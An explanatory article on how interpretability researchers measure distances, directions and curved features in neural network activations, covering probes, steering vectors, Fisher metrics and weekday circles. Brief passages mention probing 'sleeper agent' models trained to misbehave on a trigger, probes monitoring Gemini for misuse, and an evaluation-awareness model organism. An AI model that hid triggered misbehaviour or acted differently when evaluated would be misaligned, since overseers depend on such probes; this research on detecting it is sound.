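# Measuring distance between neural network activations: Euclidean defaults and the network's own geometry

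## Activations, directions and distances

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them through a series of layers, and computes its answer from the last of them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Researchers often treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They measure how close two points are, find the direction from one group of points to another, and move points to see how the answer changes. The usual tools are based on Euclidean geometry, in which the shortest path is a straight line and a unit of length is the same everywhere, but training does not guarantee that this geometry fits the network.

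### From a prompt to a probability

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, put questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table that it learned in training. The vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a second step (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own, and both steps add their result to what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this, with some rescaling left out, as

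$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention step. An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 coordinates, the figure that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives for layer 19. A short question already produces hundreds of activations, one for every token at every layer, so any claim about "the" activation for a prompt depends on a choice of layer and position.

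The last layer's activation at the last token, written $\lambda$ below, decides the next token. The model keeps an unembedding matrix, which contains one vector $\gamma_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. It multiplies $\lambda$ with each of these to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \lambda) = \frac{\exp(\lambda^\top \gamma_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda^\top \gamma_{y'})}.$$

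Together, these probabilities form the output distribution. For the question about Monday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the remainder to Thursday and Saturday. The denominator sums over all tokens, so raising Friday's score lowers the probability of every other token. An activation at an earlier layer affects the output only through all the later layers, and even the final activation must pass through the softmax. The output distribution is therefore a nonlinear function of the activation at any layer.

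### A feature as a direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, and how far an activation extends along that direction gives the degree to which the feature is present. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the sentiment of a review or the day of the week. On this view an activation is roughly a sum,

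$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with a fixed direction $\phi_i$ for each feature and a strength $\alpha_i$ that depends on the input.

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in their vectors was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The name came into wide use after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025.

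Some theory supports the idea that language models represent concepts as directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) built a simplified mathematical model in which yes-or-no concepts determine both the text and the next token. They proved that training on next-token prediction, together with the tendencies of gradient descent, pushes each concept towards a single direction. The theorems concern the final layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a mismatch that nobody has explained well.

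The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak version covers only some. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current language models, because researchers have found features that lie on circles and other multidimensional shapes. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment can refute the weak version, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want every claim to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it divides the hypothesis into many narrow questions that must be answered separately.

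Some features, such as the day of the week, are not present "to some degree" in the way that a review can be more or less positive. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes directions along which a network stores the cosine of an angle. Doubling such a value does not strengthen the feature, because the result is either the cosine of a different angle or a number above 1, which is not the cosine of any angle.

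### Three tools built on directions

The simplest tool compares two activations. Euclidean distance $\|u - v\|$ measures the gap between them, while cosine similarity measures only the angle:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, which makes sense if features are directions and a researcher cares about which features are present and not about the overall scale. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can each be computed from the other, since $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

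Word analogies were an early test. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", a program computes woman − man + king and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on such analogies, but Lee and colleagues report that it scored below 30% on a larger benchmark.

The second tool reads a feature off an activation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation coordinates, with weights that a researcher fits to labelled examples. For a yes-or-no feature it usually takes the form

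$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where fitting chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Probes have had the best record of the three. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The board was the same in both cases, and only the choice of feature differed.

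MacDiarmid and colleagues probed "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the probe's direction from a handful of unrelated yes-or-no answers about doing something dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that the probe reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC, or AUC for short, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the triggered activations lay so far from the others that many directions would have separated them.

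Google DeepMind now runs probes in the public versions of its Gemini models to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes beat some language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Those probes are more elaborate than the formula above, and probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones. Other features are harder to detect with linear probes. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten linear probes predicted a marker in the model's output with a median AUC of 0.661.

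An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about a feature, but not that later layers use it. The probe's weights also need not point along the direction that represents the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which the feature "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The weights that read "cat" without interference from "happy" are (1, −1), because their dot product with the first vector is 1 and with the second is 0. Adding (1, 0) to an activation increases only "cat", while adding the probe's weights also reduces "happy".

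The third tool changes the model's behaviour. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to an activation while the model runs. The common recipe averages the activations over two sets of prompts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and subtracts:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{unwanted}], \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

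with $\alpha$ setting the strength. For weekdays, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses $c_t - c_s$, where $c_s$ is the mean activation over prompts about day $s$ and $c_t$ the mean for the target day $t$. Steering of this kind can change whether a model refuses a request, how helpful it is and what style it writes in.

Steering is less dependable than probing. A steering vector that works on average can still have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Tan and colleagues had found that some behaviours were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat and others were not. Braun studied the same model on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, and found that steering tends to be more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of training activations have a high cosine similarity to their average. Braun suggests that a single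 direction is sometimes too crude an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

### Measuring length

The alternatives to straight-line tools need a little more vocabulary, and a map of the world supplies most of it. On a plain map with longitude running across and latitude running up, one degree of longitude has the same width everywhere. On the ground it spans about 111 kilometres at the equator and about 56 at 60 degrees north. A metric is a rule that corrects for this. At each point $p$ it supplies a matrix $G(p)$, and a small step $v$ from that point has length $\sqrt{v^\top G(p)\, v}$. For the map, with steps in degrees (latitude first) and lengths in kilometres,

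$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 111^2 & 0 \\ 0 & (111\cos(\text{latitude}))^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The length of a path $p(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, is the total of its small steps:

$$\text{length} = \int_0^1 \sqrt{v(t)^\top G(p(t))\, v(t)}\; dt,$$

where $v(t)$ is the rate at which the point $p(t)$ moves as $t$ increases.

A geodesic is a shortest path between two points under a given metric. Madrid and New York lie at nearly the same latitude, so the straight line between them on the map runs almost due west, but the geodesic bends north, where a degree of longitude covers less distance.

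The Earth's surface is also a manifold, a shape that looks flat from close enough. Manifolds can be curves or higher-dimensional shapes too. On-manifold distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the shape. From pole to pole, it is about 20,000 kilometres, while a straight tunnel through the centre would be about 12,700 kilometres long.

The metric of the map can be derived from the function that takes each pair of map coordinates to a place in three-dimensional space. The Jacobian $J$ of this function is the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output, so a small step $v$ on the map becomes a step $Jv$ in space. The ordinary length of that step is $\sqrt{v^\top J^\top J\, v}$, so the map's metric is $G = J^\top J$. The same method can define the length of a step in activation space by how much the step changes the network's output distribution,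 once there is a way to measure that change.

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the value. For small changes, however, it behaves like a squared length, and the Fisher information metric is the metric that matches it.

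Euclidean distance is the special case in which $G$ is the identity matrix at every point. Every step then has its ordinary length, and the geodesics are straight lines. Wurgaft and colleagues describe ordinary steering as movement along a geodesic of this flat metric. The flat metric is an assumption, and Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, see little reason to expect it to hold. They argue that two activations should count as close when they lead to similar outputs.

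### Curved data and unequal effects

Euclidean distance can mislead in two ways. The activations a network produces may lie on a curved shape, so that a straight line between two of them passes through points the network never produces. Steps of equal length may also change the output by unequal amounts. People often use "geometry" for both problems, but either can occur without the other.

Data can lie on a curve even when steps of equal length have equal effects on the output. For example, a network might have an activation with two coordinates and output a Gaussian distribution over locations, centred on those coordinates with a fixed standard deviation $s$ in every direction. If all its inputs describe places on a circular road, the activations form a circle, and the midpoint between two opposite activations is the centre, where no activation occurs. Yet a step of length $d$ changes the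 output by a KL divergence of $d^2/(2s^2)$, whatever its direction and starting point. Euclidean distance therefore measures effects on the output exactly in this example, but it does not indicate where the data lie.

In the reverse case, a network's final activation is a single number $x$, and the two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no", have scores $x$ and 0. The activations lie on a straight line, so there is no curve to follow. The probability of "yes" is $\sigma(x)$. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises it from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.120. Moving from $x = 5$ to $x = 6$ raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%, a KL divergence of 0.0025. The two steps are equally long, but the first produces about 49 times the KL divergence.

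Real models can have both problems. Measuring distance along a curve fitted to the activations deals with the first. The pullback Fisher metric, which measures an activation step by the size of the output change it causes, deals with the second. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that in the tasks they studied, including weekdays, paths that follow the activations are approximately the same as paths that follow the network's usual outputs. The shortest path under the pullback Fisher metric may not match either. In the network with the circular road, it cuts straight across the circle, while the activations and the outputs they produce go around it.

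## Why Euclidean distance and cosine similarity depend on the choice of coordinates

Two networks can give the same answer to every input even when the activations of one are a stretched or sheared copy of the activations of the other. The distances and angles between activations then differ between the two networks. This problem is separate from curved data and unequal effects, which would be problems even if there were only one way to write down an activation.

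### The reparameterisation argument

Suppose that a layer ends with a matrix multiplication, which produces the activation $h$, and that the rest of the network does only one thing with $h$: it multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Pick any invertible matrix $A$. Multiply the layer's own weights by $A$, so that it produces $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The next step then computes

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh,$$

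exactly as before. Everything later in the network stays the same, so no comparison of inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart. The squared distance between two activations $u$ and $v$, however, is now

$$\|Au - Av\|^2 = (u-v)^\top A^\top A\,(u-v).$$

The squared distance after applying $A$ equals $\|u-v\|^2$ for every pair only if $A^\top A$ is the identity matrix, which makes $A$ a rotation or a reflection. Any other $A$ changes some of the distances, even though the network behaves the same. Measuring Euclidean distance after applying $A$ is equivalent to using the metric $G = A^\top A$ on the original activations.

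For example, suppose the next step computes a single score with weights (3, 5), so that the activation (1, 0) scores 3 and (0, 1) scores 5. The cosine similarity of the two activations is 0. Now apply the shear that leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). If the weights change to (3, 2) to compensate, the scores are still 3 and 5, but the cosine similarity is now 0.71.

Rescaling an axis can also change which of two points is nearer to a third. For example, (1, 0) is nearer to the origin than (0, 2), but stretching the first axis by a factor of four moves the first point to (4, 0), making the second point nearer.

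In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how large such changes can be in small image classifiers. Cain inserted an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse in the final classifier. For handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same and no score moved by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Cain also tried a matrix whose greatest stretch was 20 times its smallest, and about 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbour. Changes of this kind follow from the algebra, so the experiment mainly adds their sizes, which depend on the matrices Cain chose. It does not measure how far apart the coordinates of two separately trained networks would be.

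### Do trained networks sit in arbitrary coordinates?

The best reply to this argument is that larger models may not allow every choice of coordinates. Cain concedes that normalisation layers and residual connections, the additions that carry each activation forward to the next layer, may restrict the choice.

Llama and many other language models apply RMS normalisation before each attention and MLP step. This operation divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, which is its length up to a constant. Suppose that someone applies $A$ before the normalisation and hopes to undo it afterwards with a matrix $B$. Then

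$$\frac{BAh}{\|Ah\|} = \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

must hold for every $h$. That is possible only if $A$ changes the length of every vector by the same factor, so $A$ must be a rotation or reflection, perhaps combined with a uniform change of scale. The fourfold stretch fails because it lengthens (1, 0) but not (0, 2). Rotations leave every Euclidean distance and every cosine intact, and a uniform change of scale multiplies all distances by the same number. The residual connections tighten things further, since the same $A$ has to apply at every layer.

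Training also favours some coordinates over others. Weight decay, a common training penalty, pushes down the sum of the squared weights. If two weights in a chain must have a product of 6, the penalty is lowest, at 12, when both equal $\sqrt{6}$. Multiplying the first weight by four and dividing the second by four makes the intermediate value four times as large and leaves the product at 6, but raises the penalty to about 96. Popular optimisers such as Adam also set a separate step size for each weight, so they do not treat all coordinate systems alike.

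The architecture fixes Euclidean distances, up to a common scale, in the residual stream, the main stream of activations between layers where most researchers read and steer. The fact that some matrix could change a distance measured there is not enough reason to dismiss it, because most such matrices would also change what the model computes.

The fourfold stretch is still possible at other places in the same network. After dividing by the length, RMS normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Just after that multiplication, the first coordinate can be stretched by multiplying its gain by four and dividing the matching weights in the next matrix by four. The final activation $\lambda$, which the unembedding matrix turns into scores, is at such a point. In a model that keeps separate tables for its input and output vectors, stretching $\lambda$ this way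 changes nothing else.

Another case is attention, where several heads run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector $q$ at the current position and a key vector $k$ at each position it can read from, and the product $q^\top k$ determines how much it reads from that position. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every product the same but can change lengths and cosines. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which narrows the choice of $\Lambda$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that each pair of rotated coordinates can still have its own scale, so lengths and cosines still depend on the choice of coordinates.

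This has a practical consequence for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could delete different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k_1-k_2),$$

which is the mean squared change in $q^\top k$ when one key replaces the other. This number survives any allowed $\Lambda$. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, only that cosines between keys can explain why.

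Even a well-defined distance may not reflect similarity of meaning. Weight decay, for example, selects coordinates that keep the weights small, whether or not distances in those coordinates track meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyzes this problem in simple linear models that learn a vector for each item. In some of these models, the training objective left the cosine similarities undetermined. In others, the penalty on the weights determined them, so changing the type of penalty would also change which items looked alike.

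*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts this result for models trained with plain dot products, but attributes it to the mismatch between training and evaluation. If training forces all vectors to have length 1, the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely, and cosine similarity is well defined. This is a good defence for text-search models trained this way, but it does not cover the unembedding vectors of a typical language model, which enter the softmax through dot products and can have any length.

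### A few dimensions can dominate

Even where the architecture fixes the coordinates, a few of them can outweigh the rest. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, almost entirely because they share the same large first coordinate. Without it, their similarity is 0. A coordinate that never changes has no effect on Euclidean distance, but one that varies over a wide range can dominate it.

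Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in language models of the time. Between one and five dimensions drove the variation in similarity, and removing a single dimension often completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar. But these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour, and seemed to have a narrow set of functions, such as handling punctuation and position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising activations before comparing them, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

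Dominant directions can make other linear measures misleading too. Researchers use $R^2$, the share of the variance in the data that a fitted model accounts for, to check whether an image model represents an object as a sum of separate parts, such as one for shape and one for colour. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) constructs an example in which the activations contain no information about one of the two properties, yet $R^2$ is still 0.991.

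Cosines between unembedding vectors also depend on an arbitrary choice of origin. Adding the same vector $\beta$ to every $\gamma_y$ changes these cosines, but it adds the same amount, $\lambda^\top\beta$, to every token's score, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared these cosines across models and found that one model's pattern was negatively correlated with that of every other model. Subtracting each model's mean vector raised the agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885.

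A more thorough remedy is whitening, which multiplies activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix (Cain uses $\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$). In the new coordinates, the data vary equally in every direction. Whitening also removes most of the dependence on coordinates, because two networks whose activations differ only by an invertible matrix will differ only by a rotation or reflection after whitening. But small variations then count as much as large ones. In Cain's digit classifier, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in the weakest direction to 36.6 in the strongest, so whitening stretched the weakest about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest directions are noise, this stretching makes the distances less informative.

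### The causal inner product

Whitening is a convention, and it would be better to have a reason for it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) offer one for the last layer of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from the reparameterisation argument that replacing $\gamma_y$ with $A\gamma_y + \beta$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all probabilities the same. Training therefore cannot determine the inner product (a rule, such as the dot product, that defines lengths and angles), so they add a requirement about meaning.

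A causal inner product makes the directions of any two "causally separable" concepts perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-to-French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change in both ways at once.

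To find such a product, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French should not help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space. Under these assumptions the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors gives a suitable product:

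$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, y.$$

This does remove the dependence on coordinates. If someone multiplies all unembedding vectors by $A$, the covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and

$$(Ax)^\top \left(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\right)^{-1}(Ay) = x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} y.$$

For instance, stretching the first axis by a factor of four multiplies the variance along it by 16, and the inverse covariance cancels the increase.

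The product also links two directions that represent the same concept. One is among the unembedding vectors, such as the step from "king" to "queen". The other is among the final activations, and moving an activation along it makes "queen" more likely than "king" without favouring French over English. Multiplying the first direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives the second, so in principle a researcher can build a steering vector from pairs of words, without finding pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

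Park and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement does not determine a unique inner product. In $d$ dimensions it leaves $d$ positive numbers free, or 4,096 numbers for a 4,096-dimensional space. They set them all to 1 for simplicity, without a principled reason for choosing that value.

In Llama 2 7B, they reported that separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* later studied 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and found them largely separable under the same product. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses it to place contexts and tokens in a shared space before looking for hierarchies of concepts.

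Almost any two concepts look perpendicular after whitening in a space this large. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq et al., 2025) examines a follow-up study that applied the same whitening to Gemma 2B, a small Google model. It reports that "joy" was perpendicular to "sadness", though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random objects were also perpendicular, as were concepts in an untrained unembedding matrix. The cosine of two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.02 for this model's 2,048 dimensions, so finding right angles is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

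This criticism seems to rule out perpendicularity as evidence. The algebra above still holds, and the causal inner product remains a consistent way to compare directions at the last layer. But the method only works for concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and Golechha and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the pair would be for sycophancy or truthfulness. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the last layer, although researchers often cite it to support work on earlier ones.

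### One hypothesis or several

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a researcher has to say which changes of coordinates should leave a given claim true. The claim that a feature is a constant step between activations is about a vector $v$, which becomes $Av$ when each activation $h$ becomes $Ah$. The claim that a linear probe can read the feature is about weights $w$, which must become $A^{-\top}w$ for the probe's outputs to stay the same. Because $v$ and $w$ have the same number of coordinates, it is easy to treat them as the same kind of object.

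Steering vectors and probe weights respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose a steering vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 1. Stretching the first axis by a factor of four changes the steering vector to (4, 1) and the probe's weights to (0.25, 1). Both work as well as before, but their cosine similarity drops to 0.47. Comparing probes with steering vectors by cosine similarity therefore assumes a geometry that isn't needed to use either one alone.

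Yao and colleagues sorted common measurements by the largest set of changes that each survives. Some of their entries are:

| Allowed changes of coordinates | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Number of dimensions that the centred activations span; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, plus a shift | Cosine between two directions; nearest neighbours; the leading principal components |
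| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Distance between activations; size of a steering intervention |

Measurements in the upper rows are also unchanged by the smaller sets of coordinate changes in the rows below them. The cosine in the second row is between directions, such as differences of activations. Shifting the origin can still change the cosine between two raw activations, which is how a large shared mean distorts cosine similarity.

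A single study can use methods from different rows, which is easy to miss. In well-known work on how chatbots refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues computed one "refusal direction" and added it to activations at its original length. They also rescaled it to length 1 and removed the activations' component along it. The original length affects only the first intervention. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions work, but argue that they support somewhat different claims.

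Methods that compare whole networks can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, prove that their similarity measure does not change under rotations of the activation space. This is enough unless the coordinates at that point in the network can also be stretched without changing what the network computes.

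Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the distances in that model are facts about it. But if a reparameterisation could have changed a measurement without changing the model's function, they want evidence that the measurement is stable across training runs before anyone treats it as more than a fact about one run. This is a sensible demand, but researchers rarely provide such evidence.

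### Comparing ten trained models

Picozzi provides evidence of roughly this kind, although by comparing different models and not repeated runs of one. Ten language models, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, processed the same 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia. For every pair of beginnings, Picozzi measured how far apart a model's two output distributions were, using the Fisher–Rao distance

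$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos \sum_y \sqrt{p(y)\,q(y)},$$

which is the length of the shortest path between $p$ and $q$ under the Fisher information metric. This gives each model a ranking of 19,900 pairs from nearest to farthest. Rank agreement between two models is 1 if their rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The mean agreement was 0.88. When Picozzi ranked the pairs by the cosine distance between activations instead, it was 0.62 for a middle layer and 0.61 for the last.

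The high agreement between outputs is not very surprising, because all ten models learned to predict similar text. Picozzi proves that models which predict the same text well enough must also have similar output distances. Training does not constrain the activations as strongly, so their agreement of 0.62 is fairly high. Shuffling the sentence beginnings gives an agreement of about 0.001, so separately trained models share much of their activation geometry, even though their behaviour does not require it.

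The gap between outputs and middle-layer activations also depends on the measure. On a second set of 160 prompts built from templates, rank agreement was 0.935 for outputs and 0.755 for middle-layer activations. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours gave 0.778 and 0.710, and centred kernel alignment, another standard way to compare representations, gave 0.975 and 0.935. Part of the gap in rank agreement may therefore come from cosine distance rather than from the activations themselves.

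Picozzi also tested the reparameterisation argument by multiplying each model's activations by its own random invertible matrix. This necessarily left agreement between outputs unchanged, but agreement between cosine distances fell by 28% when the greatest stretch was 1,000 times the smallest. That loss is moderate for such a severe distortion, which suggests that a rough ordering of near and far can survive a poor choice of coordinates.

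None of this tests whether activation distances are informative within a single model. Two models could differ in which activations are close even if the distances in each model described its processing well. Picozzi's separate tests of predicted output changes and of steering address that question more directly. Distances between next-token distributions miss any information in an activation that affects only later words.

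## Features that form circles, helices and other curves

A cyclic feature, such as the day of the week, does not fit along a single line. Researchers have found several features that lie on circles or more complicated curves, the first of them in networks small enough to analyze completely.

### Circles in networks trained on arithmetic

In addition modulo $P$, the numbers return to 0 after $P-1$, like the hours on a clock. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained small networks on sums, with a learned vector for each number. In the networks that could solve modular sums left out of training, these vectors formed a circle.

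Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers, the type of network behind language models, use such circles. The network turns a number $a$ into an angle $\omega a$ and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Here $\omega = 2\pi k/P$, and the whole number $k$ sets how many turns the full range of numbers makes. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, through identities such as

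$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

The wrap-around needs no extra step because 370 degrees and 10 degrees have the same cosine (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score that follows $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer. A single low-frequency circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbors. For $P = 113$ and $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, but for $k = 35$ it scores −0.37. The networks therefore add up the scores from several circles, each with its own frequency. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

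Deleting parts of the activations confirms that the circles matter. In a simplified version of the experiment, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* kept only the sine and cosine directions and replaced the other dimensions, over 90% of the total, with their averages. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Removing only the sine and cosine directions instead cut accuracy to 3%.

The same circle can support more than one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues named the procedure above the "Clock" and found that some networks use another, the "Pizza". In the Pizza, the network adds the two points on the circle. The sum lies at half the total angle, $\omega(a+b)/2$, so a later step has to double it. Further tests are therefore needed to tell which algorithm a network with a circle in its activations uses.

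### Weekdays and months in language models

These small networks were trained only on arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for similar shapes in models trained on ordinary text. They first needed a way to distinguish a truly two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together.

Their definition calls a feature $\mathbf{f}$ reducible if some rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{c}$ split it into two parts,

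$$\mathbf{R}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix},$$

that meet one of two conditions. The first is that $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are statistically independent; Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. The second is that the feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, in one of which $\mathbf{b}$ is always zero. A set of directions for dog breeds, of which only one is active at a time, would qualify. A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible.

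A feature is reducible if its coordinates are independent or if a share of its points lies on a straight line. A full circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no line contains more than two of its points. Seven exact points on a circle are a harder case, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the points and so meets the second condition. Engels and colleagues therefore measure the degree to which a feature meets each condition. One measure is how much information the two coordinates share under the rotation that makes them most independent, and the other is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band.

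Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Two dictionary vectors would be enough to span a circle, but most points would then need both, and training penalises using more vectors for each activation. The autoencoder is therefore likely to learn many vectors, each similar to its neighbours and covering one stretch of the circle. The researchers grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

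In layer 7 of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, this method produced ordered circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B it produced circles for weekdays and months. The radius of each GPT-2 circle varied with how strongly the group was active, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th on the combined measure of irreducibility, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they do not know whether their method missed other shapes or few exist.

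Next they tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

For the causal test, Engels and colleagues took the top five principal components of the activations at the weekday's token, which are the directions along which these activations vary most. Within these components, they fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle. They then moved a prompt's activation to the place of a different day and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. They computed the replacement from the formula for the circle, not from a real activation for the other day,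 so success would mean that the position on the circle was enough.

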